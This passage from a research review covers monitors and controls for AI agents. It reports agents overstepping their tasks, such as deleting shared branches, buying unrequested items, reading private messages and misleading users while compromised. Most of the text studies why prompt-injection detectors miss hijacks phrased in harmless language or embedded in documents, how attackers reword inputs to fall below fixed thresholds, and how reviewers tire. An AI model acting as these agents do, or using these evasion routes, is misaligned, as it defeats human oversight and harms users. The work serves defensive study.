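To test why the detectors miss so many hijacks, Biswas then separately varied whether the injected instruction was harmful or harmless-sounding and whether it appeared alone or inside a document. The table gives the average attack scores.

| Detector | Harmless-sounding, alone | Harmless-sounding, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
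|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Placing instructions inside documents raised the score only for harmless-sounding instructions on Prompt Guard 86M, from 0.001 to 0.005. A detector that recognised injections by their structure would give higher scores to instructions inside documents. Prompt Guard 86M's scores depended mainly on whether the wording was harmful, so they barely rose for a hijack in polite, ordinary language.

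Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of an injected instruction. The evidence is clearest for Prompt Guard 86M. Protect AI's detector scored harmless-sounding instructions higher than harmful ones when they stood alone, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Its score for harmless-sounding instructions fell by a factor of seven when they were placed inside a document.

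To test whether length alone lowers scores, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of either a normal document or neutral padding. Protect AI's detector gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. The difference must come from the content of the surrounding text, not its length.

This is a problem for an office agent, because an instruction to export records or forward a file sounds like ordinary work. Biswas didn't test such instructions, however. The hijacks changed the form of the model's answer and weren't designed to steal data or trigger a tool call.

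Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for the larger Prompt Guard, helps explain the result. The model is meant to flag only prompts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for injections, which Meta dropped because the objective was "too broad to be useful". Many of the hijacks are therefore arguably outside Prompt Guard 2's intended scope, but a developer who relies on it to screen an agent's documents is still exposed to them.

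### Whether the missed attacks work

A missed attack does harm only if the agent's model acts on it. Biswas had two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, summarise the documents containing the 210 injections, with no other defence in place. The 7B model followed 41% of the injected instructions and the 3B model 43%, while the same behaviour almost never appeared with clean documents. Both models followed every instruction to put emoji in the answer.

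The detectors might still have been useful if most of the attacks they missed had failed. The table compares each detector's miss rate on all 210 injections with its miss rate on the ones that worked.

| Detector | All injections missed | Working injections missed, 7B model | Working injections missed, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 68% | 64% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard 86M | 56% | 60% | 53% |
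| Prompt Guard 22M | 95% | 97% | 98% |

The detectors miss successful and failed attacks at nearly the same rate, so there is no sign that they are better at catching the ones that succeed. A moderate difference is still possible. On the 7B model, for example, 44% of the attacks missed by Prompt Guard 86M succeeded, compared with 37% of those it caught, and the confidence intervals overlap.

About a quarter of all the injections got past Prompt Guard 86M and worked on the 7B model. A more capable or better defended model might follow fewer of them. Biswas also found that rewording the injections made two of the detectors miss more of them, although many of the reworded attacks no longer worked.

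### How much a severity near 1 means

The high severity follows partly from the low thresholds. A detector with a threshold of 0.004 can miss only attacks that score below 0.004, so its severity has to be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and replies that the missed attacks scored well below the thresholds, by a factor of two to thirty. This reply is weak for Prompt Guard 86M, because the document attacks that detector missed scored about 0.002 on average, as they would if their scores were spread evenly between 0 and the threshold.

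These detectors also give most harmless inputs a score close to 0. Two earlier versions of the experiment, which Biswas discarded as invalid, produced a severity near 0.99 as well. One scored injected instructions without any document around them. The other counted ordinary requests, such as recommending a book, as attacks, and its attacks and harmless documents had almost the same average score. A severity near 1 therefore doesn't show that a detector is unusually sure about the attacks it misses, since it may just be scoring them the way it scores most harmless inputs. Software that treats the score as a probability is affected the same way in either case.

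Some of the comparisons are also less clean than they look:

- Only 60 of the attacks insert harmful text into a document, and Prompt Guard 86M missed just 13 of them. Its true miss rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 33%.
- The document attacks all come from one benchmark, with the instruction always at the end. Half of these inputs were no longer than 19 tokens, much shorter than a typical email.
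- About four harmless prompts determine each threshold, because 1% of 399 is four. deepset, the software company that assembled them, used questions and keyword searches, which look nothing like the documents in the later tests.
- The direct injections may be unfair to Protect AI's detector. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the collection as English, German and French prompts with a focus on political bias, and the detector handles only English. Language can't be the whole explanation, since the multilingual Prompt Guard 86M missed almost as many.
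- The jailbreaks may flatter the same detector. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists the jailbreak collection among its training data and says that the model doesn't detect jailbreaks. Its low miss rate there may partly reflect examples it had already seen. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, proposes testing such classifiers on whole datasets left out of training.

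Biswas is the study's only author, but the code and data are public, and Biswas planned the comparison of severity with miss rates in advance. The tests of wording and structure and the comparison with a judge were not planned in advance, and Biswas says their results need confirmation on other detectors and datasets.

Meta reports much better results in its model card, where Prompt Guard 86M caught 97.5% of attacks in a private set of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate. With the threshold set for the same rate, it caught 47% of Biswas's direct injections. Both figures can be right because the attacks are so different. Prompt Guard also caught 99% of the jailbreaks in Biswas's test, which is close to Meta's figure.

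### A second test at the default threshold

Nobody appears to have repeated Biswas's study exactly, but a team at eBay tested both Prompt Guards in *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). The threshold was 0.5, so a missed attack could score anything up to 0.5. The team also tested Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, and GPT-5.5, which stated an attack probability in its answer. They used 47,611 inputs, 88% of them attacks.

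| Detector | Attacks missed | Average attack score of the misses | The same after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 86M | 93.2% | 0.011 | 0.287 |
| Prompt Guard 22M | 90.8% | 0.017 | 0.234 |
| Jev | 64.9% | 0.163 | not applied |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.1% | 0.059 | 0.131 |

Prompt Guard's misses again had scores close to 0, even though this time the threshold allowed higher ones. This is the best evidence that Biswas's main finding isn't just a result of the low thresholds. But Jev's misses had an average score of 0.163, so not every detector is nearly certain about the attacks it misses.

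Temperature scaling made the scores on the missed attacks less extreme, but they all stayed below the 0.5 threshold. This could still help a system that sends requests with middling scores to a reviewer, because a score of 0.29 is more likely to fall in the middle band than one of 0.01.

Over all inputs, Prompt Guard 86M had an ECE of 0.821 in Lan and colleagues' test and 0.062 in Biswas's test of harmful text in documents. Most of the inputs in the first test were attacks, but only 7% were in the second, so confidently missed attacks could account for most of the first ECE and very little of the second.

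The two studies aren't independent. BIPIA supplied 86% of Lan and colleagues' attacks, and these may include some of the ordinary requests that Biswas removed. Most of the other inputs came from *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), which adds disguised attacks and harmless prompts that resemble injections.

Biswas predicts that sending a detector's uncertain inputs to a reviewer would help least where review is most needed, because attacks the detector confidently misses would not be sent. Lan and colleagues' results only partly support this. They sent GPT-5.5 the inputs that Prompt Guard 86M was least sure about, and had to send 91.9% of all inputs before the combined system missed no more than 1% of attacks. Attacks that Prompt Guard missed made up 82% of all inputs. If the reviewer caught every attack it saw, reaching the same target would have required sending about 81% of inputs with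 a perfect choice and about 99% with a random one. The detector's confidence was therefore better than chance for choosing what to review. The reviewer's threshold was also very strict, and the combined system blocked 41% of the harmless inputs.

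## Whether a threshold set in testing holds in use

Biswas set Protect AI's detector to flag 1% of harmless prompts, but it then flagged 40% of harmless documents. A developer who promises that "at most 1% of the requests we let through are risky" could be wrong in the same way. The promise depends on the requests in use resembling those in the test, though it doesn't require a calibrated score.

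Suppose the classifier gives each request a risk score, and the agent accepts a request (acts on it without checking) if the score is below a threshold.

### The risk among accepted requests

Messoudi and Mansar split the risk among accepted requests into two parts:

$$\text{risk} = \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{accepted}] + \mathbb{E}[m(S) - S \mid \text{accepted}]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the accepted requests, $S$ is the score, and $m(S)$ is the share of requests with that score that are actually risky. The first part is the average score of the accepted requests, and the second is their average calibration error. If the accepted requests have an average score of 0.004, or 0.4%, but 1.2% of them are risky, the average error is 0.8 percentage points and the developer has broken the promise.

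Calibration errors above the threshold don't affect the risk among accepted requests, and errors below it can cancel out. The ECE averages over all requests, so it is a poor measure of error on the accepted ones. Suppose the ECE is 0.01, which would be excellent, and the agent accepts 80% of requests. If all the error falls on accepted requests, it averages 0.0125 there. With a threshold of 1%, the real risk could then be as high as 2.25%.

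The two parts add up to the share of accepted requests that are risky. A developer with labelled requests can measure that share directly, without having to interpret the classifier's scores.

### Learn then Test

A count on a limited sample can look good by luck, especially if the developer tries many thresholds and keeps the best. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with both problems in three steps:

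1. Choose a list of candidate thresholds without looking at the held-out requests.
2. For each threshold, assume that the real risk is above the limit, and calculate how likely the held-out requests would be to look as good as they do. This is the p-value.
3. Certify the thresholds with low enough p-values, after correcting for the number of tests.

The developer can then use whichever certified threshold accepts the most requests. For the second step, Messoudi and Mansar use an exact binomial calculation. If $N$ held-out requests score below the threshold and $K$ of them are risky, the p-value for a limit of α is

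$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \binom{N}{k} \alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

Take 1,000 labelled requests to the office agent, a limit of 1%, and a 10% chance of wrongly certifying a threshold. The counts are invented:

| Threshold | Accepted | Risky among them | Observed risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 400 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.018 |
| 0.005 | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 750 | 3 | 0.40% | 0.058 |
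| 0.02 | 850 | 6 | 0.71% | 0.255 |
| 0.05 | 920 | 9 | 0.98% | 0.561 |

If the real risk at a threshold of 0.01 were 1%, the 750 requests would include 7.5 risky ones on average, and three or fewer only 5.8% of the time. At 0.02, the observed risk is still below 1%, but a classifier with a real risk of 1% would have an observed risk this low or lower about a quarter of the time.

The correction matters because each additional test is another chance to certify an unsafe threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of certifying at least one in $n$ independent tests of unsafe thresholds as $1 - (1-\delta)^n$, where $\delta$ is the error allowed in each test. With five tests and $\delta$ = 10%, that chance is 41%.

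The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the allowed error by the number of tests. Each p-value must then be at most 0.02, so only the first two thresholds pass and the agent accepts 60% of requests. A less conservative method tests the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 10%, because a false certification can happen only if the first unsafe threshold passes. In the example, the first three thresholds pass, so the agent can use a threshold of 0.01 and accept 75% of requests.

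A developer who rewrites the classifier's prompt after seeing test results can't then test it on the same requests as if they were new. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) extends the Learn then Test method to cases where each new candidate prompt depends on earlier results.

Strict limits require many labelled requests. The developer needs 230 accepted requests to certify a 1% limit, even if none of them is risky. Certifying the limit of about 0.2% that we calculated for deletions would take about 1,150 accepted requests, again with none risky.

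### Testing the procedure

Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways to set a threshold. Two of these were a naive rule, which uses the risk limit itself as the threshold, and an empirical rule, which requires only that the risk observed on held-out data is within the limit. The researchers tested 47 combinations of model and dataset with six limits from 5% to 50%, for 282 settings. The tasks were moderating prompts, detecting prompt injections, judging records of agents at work and filtering search results.

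| Rule | Settings with a measurable risk | Over the limit on new test data | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

The empirical rule exceeded the limit about half the time, which is expected because it picks the loosest threshold that looks acceptable. Learn then Test did much better, but it could not certify any threshold in 129 settings. At the 5% limit, it certified a threshold in only 10 of 47 settings, and all 10 stayed within the limit on the test data. The study did not include a limit as strict as 1%.

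Learn then Test can also loosen a threshold. With a 15% risk limit on one set of prompts, Jev accepted 68.7% of the harmless prompts under the naive rule, at a risk of 3.3%. With the threshold certified by Learn then Test, it accepted 96.8% at a risk of 12.8%.

### LEC and its counterexample

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, propose a less cautious rule for deciding which answers from a language model to accept. It uses the loosest threshold at which the held-out data satisfy

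$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{accepted}} (e_i - \alpha) \le -1$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Put differently, the number of errors plus one must be at most α times the number of accepted answers. Counting risky requests as errors, the threshold of 0.02 in our example passes, because 6 − 8.5 = −2.5. The threshold of 0.05 fails, because 9 − 9.2 = −0.2. Of the five thresholds, LEC would therefore pick 0.02 and accept 85% of requests, compared with 75% under Learn then Test.

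LEC offers a weaker guarantee than Learn then Test. Learn then Test limits the chance that the chosen threshold is unsafe, while LEC aims to limit the error rate averaged over all the held-out sets the developer might have drawn. With LEC, an unlucky draw can still produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit.

LEC also covers routing systems, in which one model passes uncertain cases to another and the system abstains if both are uncertain. An agent could use a fast classifier first, then a slower one, then ask the user. The developer has to choose the two thresholds together, since the system's overall error exceeded the limit when each model was calibrated to it separately. In a test on multiple-choice questions with a 5% error limit, a small model alone accepted 20.3% of the questions, and routing the rest to a larger model raised this to 33.9%.

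The guarantee for a single model, Theorem 3.1 in the paper, is false as stated. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with 25 held-out examples and a limit of 20%, in which the error rate among accepted answers, calculated exactly, is 20.8%. Three of the researchers had also worked on LEC.

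In the counterexample, uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Answers are right for scores up to 0.10, wrong from 0.10 to 0.20, right from 0.20 to 0.60, and wrong above 0.60. As the threshold is loosened, the error rate therefore rises, falls and rises again. LEC picks the loosest threshold that passes on the held-out examples, and some thresholds pass only because those examples happen to contain unusually few errors. The proof treats the next answer as if it were one of the examples used to pick the threshold, though it played no part in that choice.

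An excess of 0.8 points is small, and the counterexample doesn't show that LEC fails on every distribution. On three question-answering benchmarks, LEC's error rate was above the limit in 21 of 60 configurations, but clearly above it in only four. Theorem 3.2, the guarantee for routing, probably needs repair too. The counterexample doesn't directly address it, but the theorem relies on the same correction, and a routing system whose second model never accepts anything is just a single model.

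The repaired method starts from a strict threshold that a separate sample has shown to be safe, and loosens it only by a limited amount. As a result, it accepts many fewer answers. For one model with a 20% limit, a repaired version accepted 77.5% of answers, while LEC accepted almost all of them. Learn then Test accepted more than this version in 51 of the 60 configurations, so it is probably the better choice for most developers, although the two methods' guarantees differ.

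### Why an attacker breaks the guarantee

In practice, the assumption about the data is a larger problem than the one in the counterexample, which involved no attacker and no change in the data. Learn then Test assumes that the held-out requests and those in use are independent draws from the same distribution. LEC and the conformal method for clarifying questions need only exchangeability, meaning that the held-out requests and the next one could swap places without changing any probabilities.

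Even ordinary use can violate both assumptions. If 50 employees wrote the 1,000 held-out requests, each person's requests probably resemble one another, so the sample contains less information than 1,000 independent requests would.

The share of risky requests can also change. Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of harmless requests and 10% of risky ones. If 20 of 1,000 requests are risky, it accepts 882 harmless requests and 2 risky ones, so 0.2% of accepted requests are risky. If 200 are risky, it accepts 720 harmless requests and 20 risky ones, and that share rises to 2.7%. An attacker could therefore push the share above 1% by sending more risky requests, without finding a better wording.

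An attacker who chooses the wording can do more damage with fewer requests. Suppose attackers send 20 of the next 1,000 requests to our office agent, all worded to score below the threshold of 0.01. If the other 980 resemble the held-out requests, the agent accepts about 735 of them. Even if the risk among those is within the 1% limit, the risk among all 755 accepted requests could be as high as 3.6%. The statistical test was correct, but the held-out requests didn't include any that people had worded to pass.

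Attackers can keep rewording a request until it gets past the threshold, which stays fixed as they try. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a similar failure among language models that communicate with each other, where the adversary acts only after calibration on clean data.

### A threshold that failed on new replies

A change in harmless data alone can make a threshold fail. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to stop injected instructions from spreading between agents. It scores an agent's reply by how closely the text resembles the records the agent has read, whereas an intent classifier scores requests.

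For each of two models, Xiao used 192 legitimate replies to set a threshold that allowed at most three false alarms (1.6%). Neither threshold flagged any of those replies. Xiao then applied the thresholds to new legitimate replies produced from different request templates and source formats.

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms at the default threshold, new replies | 70 of 192 | 98 of 192 |
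| False alarms at the stricter threshold, replies used to set it | 0 of 192 | 0 of 192 |
| False alarms at the stricter threshold, new replies | 15 of 192 | 69 of 192 |
| Working attacks detected, default threshold | 11 of 19 | no working attacks |
| Working attacks detected, stricter threshold | 1 of 19 | no working attacks |

At a 2% false alarm rate, we would expect about four false alarms in 192 replies. A larger margin for chance would probably not have prevented this. If Xiao had fixed the thresholds in advance, zero false alarms in 192 independent replies would have given a p-value of 0.02 for a 2% limit, so the thresholds would have passed a formal test.

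The change in the replies is the more likely cause. In an earlier version of the experiment, the test replies came from the same templates as the calibration replies, and the stricter thresholds raised no false alarms on them. Templates and source formats changed together in the main experiment, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Half of the legitimate replies were quotations or reused templates, which resemble their sources, so false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary email.

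The stricter threshold also eliminated nearly all detections for Luna, because the classifier ranked working attacks only slightly above legitimate replies (AUROC 0.64).

### Recalibration and monitoring

Messoudi and Mansar say that controlling the risk when the data shift, including under attack, would require periodic recalibration or methods that adapt to the shift. Recalibration works well for a one-time change. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), rewriting a model's prompt to make it reason raised the risk among accepted answers to 20.3%, above the 10% limit. A new threshold based on answers to the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, and a few hundred labelled examples were enough.

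When an attacker is involved, a recalibrated threshold is reliable only for the kind of traffic in the latest sample. If 20 of the office agent's 755 accepted requests are attacks, a random sample of 230 accepted requests would contain about six of them. The threshold would fail the test of the 1% limit, and the developer could choose a stricter one or check every request. The attacker can then look for another wording, and one that gets through will work at least until the next sample. Reviewers also have to label accepted requests that nobody complained about, because a sample of flagged requests contains none of the attacks that the classifier missed.

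The simplest way to monitor whether a classifier needs recalibrating is to compare its recent scores with those from the test. A new prompt or a new group of users would often change the scores visibly, but a careful attacker might not. In our example, the 20 attacks raise the share of accepted requests from 75% to 75.5%. Chance alone typically moves that share by about 1.4 points in a sample of 1,000, so an alarm sensitive enough to detect the attacks would often go off when there were none.

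A developer can also set separate thresholds for the arguments in a tool call that an attacker would want to change, such as the recipient of a payment. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) tests this approach. Recipients and similar targets made up about 12% of the arguments in its data, so a 1% limit on errors across all arguments could allow errors in about 8% of the targets. With separate thresholds, the method stayed within its limits under eight changed conditions. The tests included attackers who picked the least detectable of several successful prompts.

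Rahman and colleagues still don't call this a guarantee. They use the word "certificate" only if the data are exchangeable or the developer has recalibrated, and otherwise report what they observed. Rare arguments are also hard to certify. Passwords and other credentials, for example, appeared at most 22 times in each calibration set, far too few to support a 1% limit.

Formal verification doesn't assume that inputs in use follow the same distribution as those in testing. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) checks mathematically whether a guard model's score stays above its threshold throughout a region that represents harmful behaviour. If it does, no input in that region can get past the guard, however an attacker found it. The proof covers only the chosen regions, so new wording outside them could still get through. Under one choice of threshold, the certified share ranged from 55% for a classifier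 built on BERT to 90% for one built on GPT-2.

A developer can also limit how many requests each user may send. This gives attackers fewer attempts and can reduce their share of the traffic, though each wording remains as risky as before. If at most 5 of every 1,000 requests come from attackers and the rest still resemble the test data, the risk in our example is at most 1.7% even if every attack gets through, although a single attack could still export the whole customer list.

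## Whether users catch what the classifier misses

A threshold only determines which requests go to a person. Under all three views, that person is usually the user, who answers a question, approves an action or, in Zhu and Wang's design, reviews a draft. If the user approves a risky request, the check has not prevented it, so the user's error rate matters as much as the classifier's.

### Approvals in Claude Code

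The largest published test involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before taking these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans.

If 1% of the prompts were risky, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how many dangerous actions people approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were being evaluated on a coding task, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester chose.

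The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

This classifier is part of "auto mode", which replaces most permission prompts. It checks the agent's proposed actions against the user's messages, whereas an intent classifier labels the request itself. If a developer types "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project), "delete" is a correct label, but the agent might delete the shared copies when the developer meant only the local ones. Anthropic's classifier is supposed to block that deletion, so its 89% doesn't show how often an intent classifier would choose the right label.

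Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports other error rates. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, though with so few examples the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action themselves.

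*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, which produced 253 actions. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked.

### The joint error rate

The August study also makes it possible to calculate what happens when a user and a classifier work together. The testers blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed, and the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved. Both therefore blocked 137 commands, and both missed 110. These counts give the following results for four ways of combining them:

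| Arrangement | Dangerous commands that get through (of 1,053) |
|---|---|
| The user decides alone | 910 (86.4%) |
| The classifier decides alone | 116 (11.0%) |
| The classifier asks the user about every command it flags | 916 (87.0%) |
| Either of them can block a command | 110 (10.4%) |

The third arrangement is most relevant to an agent that asks when it detects a risk. It loses nearly all of the classifier's benefit, because testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it flagged. The 87.0% is probably too pessimistic, because these testers were answering routine prompts all session, and a rare prompt that explained the danger would presumably get more attention. Claude Code avoids the problem by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

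Adding the user's review to the classifier's decisions helped little in the fourth arrangement. Testers blocked 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. If testers and the classifier made mistakes independently, testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 missed commands, but they blocked only 6. The dangerous commands that a classifier misses may also be harder for people to recognise, so multiplying the two error rates would make the combined system look safer than it is.

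Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in showing that users can safely give up manual approval. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for this study, and the 0.4% from March came from different data. The 89% is hard to judge without that rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053.

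Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is in the same direction, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the harm.

### How often people block risky actions in other studies

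People did much better in two smaller experiments, though neither closely resembled ordinary use. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

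Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so removing almost half of the prompts didn't make participants noticeably more careful. But eighteen prompts may have been too few to tire anyone.

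Some approvals in Yan's study may also reflect what people wanted. Of the participants who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had requested the call. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

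In the other experiment, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better prompt helps. One of their examples is an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The user had said to send only summary totals, but the agent had earlier copied raw invoice data into the file. A prompt that shows only the file name and recipient gives the user no way to notice this. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, with one of four kinds of prompt:

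| What the prompt showed | Risky actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With more information, volunteers approved substantially fewer risky actions but took about twice as long to decide. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the risky actions. Half of the actions they saw were risky, whereas real users see far fewer risky actions and would probably be less alert.

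A prompt is also less useful if its description comes from an agent that an attacker controls. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Hossain and colleagues' best prompt takes its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, so the agent has one fewer way to mislead the user.

### Warning fatigue

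Researchers documented this problem long before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues summarise studies in which few phone users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. People also accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought. Over time, people pay less attention to repeated warnings, an effect known as habituation.

Developers report similar habits with agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 developers answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely.

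Being careful in general doesn't solve the problem either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and careless approvals are easy to forget.

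Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported file problems involving agents partly to user review. In 80 of them, the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. A few reports involved both. Automatic approval doesn't always mean less supervision, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often.

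### When more prompts let more through

Bhatia and Neuman's warning that strict thresholds teach users to stop reading prompts can be turned into a calculation. Suppose our office agent receives 1,000 requests a day, 10 of them risky, and its risk scores are calibrated. One person answers all the prompts. To represent that person's fatigue, we can use a formula from Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*:

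$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\right)$$

Here $r(\ell)$ is the chance that the reviewer blocks a risky request at prompt number $\ell$, and $C$ is the number of prompts they can handle before tiring. With $C = 25$, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 prompts, then gets two percentage points worse with each prompt until the catch rate reaches 20%. If the risky requests are spread evenly among the prompts, the results are:

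| Ask when the risk is above | Prompts a day | Risky requests among them | Average catch rate | Risky requests stopped | Risky requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 50 | 8 | 87% | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 120 | 9 | 50% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0% (every request) | 1,000 | 10 | 24% | 2.4 | 7.6 |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% is worthwhile because the extra 30 prompts contain two risky requests. Lowering it further to 1% adds 70 prompts but raises the number of risky requests the reviewer sees only from 8 to 9. This helps only if the average catch rate stays above 87% × 8/9, or about 77%. In this model the rate falls to 50%, and more risky requests get through than at the 20% threshold.

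The catch rates are assumptions, and the simulated reviewer, who starts out perfect, is far better than Anthropic's testers. Halving every catch rate would halve the number of risky requests stopped, but the 5% threshold would still be the best of the four. Turan ran a similar simulation with 125 proposed agent actions, many chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 25, asking for approval of 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, and asking for approval of all of them let 57% through. Nobody has fitted this curve to real reviewers of agents.

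Fatigue depends on how many prompts each person sees. If 50 employees shared the 120 prompts, each would see two or three a day, and this kind of fatigue might not arise. One person handling all 120 would spend about 33 minutes on them with Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt and 66 minutes with their best one. A developer who wants people to read detailed prompts therefore has a strong reason to send fewer of them.

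A real classifier can also produce many needless prompts for a small gain. Yan tested one that labels tools by their possible consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. It missed 14% of the tools in a category that a rule should have blocked entirely. Asking the user whenever the classifier's confidence was low reduced the share that could run without review only to 11%, because most of the missed tools had confident labels. It also raised needless stops from 4% to 7%. If users blocked 60% of the dangerous tools they were asked about, close to the rate for individual approvals in Yan's human study, about 12% of the tools in the category would still get through.

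### Wrong answers to clarifying questions

A clarifying question requires more than a yes or no from the user, who can answer it incorrectly. Suppose a set of possible intents contains the right one 98% of the time, and users choose correctly in 91% of those cases. The agent then gets the right intent only 89% of the time. The 91% is illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured how often real users answer an agent's clarifying questions correctly.

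The closest evidence comes from simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where language models play people with different backgrounds who give tasks to computer-use agents. The agents asked 609 questions, but only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. Of the simulated users' answers, 9% conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

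Real users may make fewer such mistakes because they know what they want, but they can't always supply the information the agent needs. *Asking What Matters* (2026) contrasts "Can you provide more details?", which is easy to answer but gives the agent little guidance, with a question about the internal state of a cache manager, which most users couldn't answer.

Even an easy question can cause the agent to fail. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent completed the original request when it didn't ask. If it had checked which years were available before asking, it could have offered the user only those.
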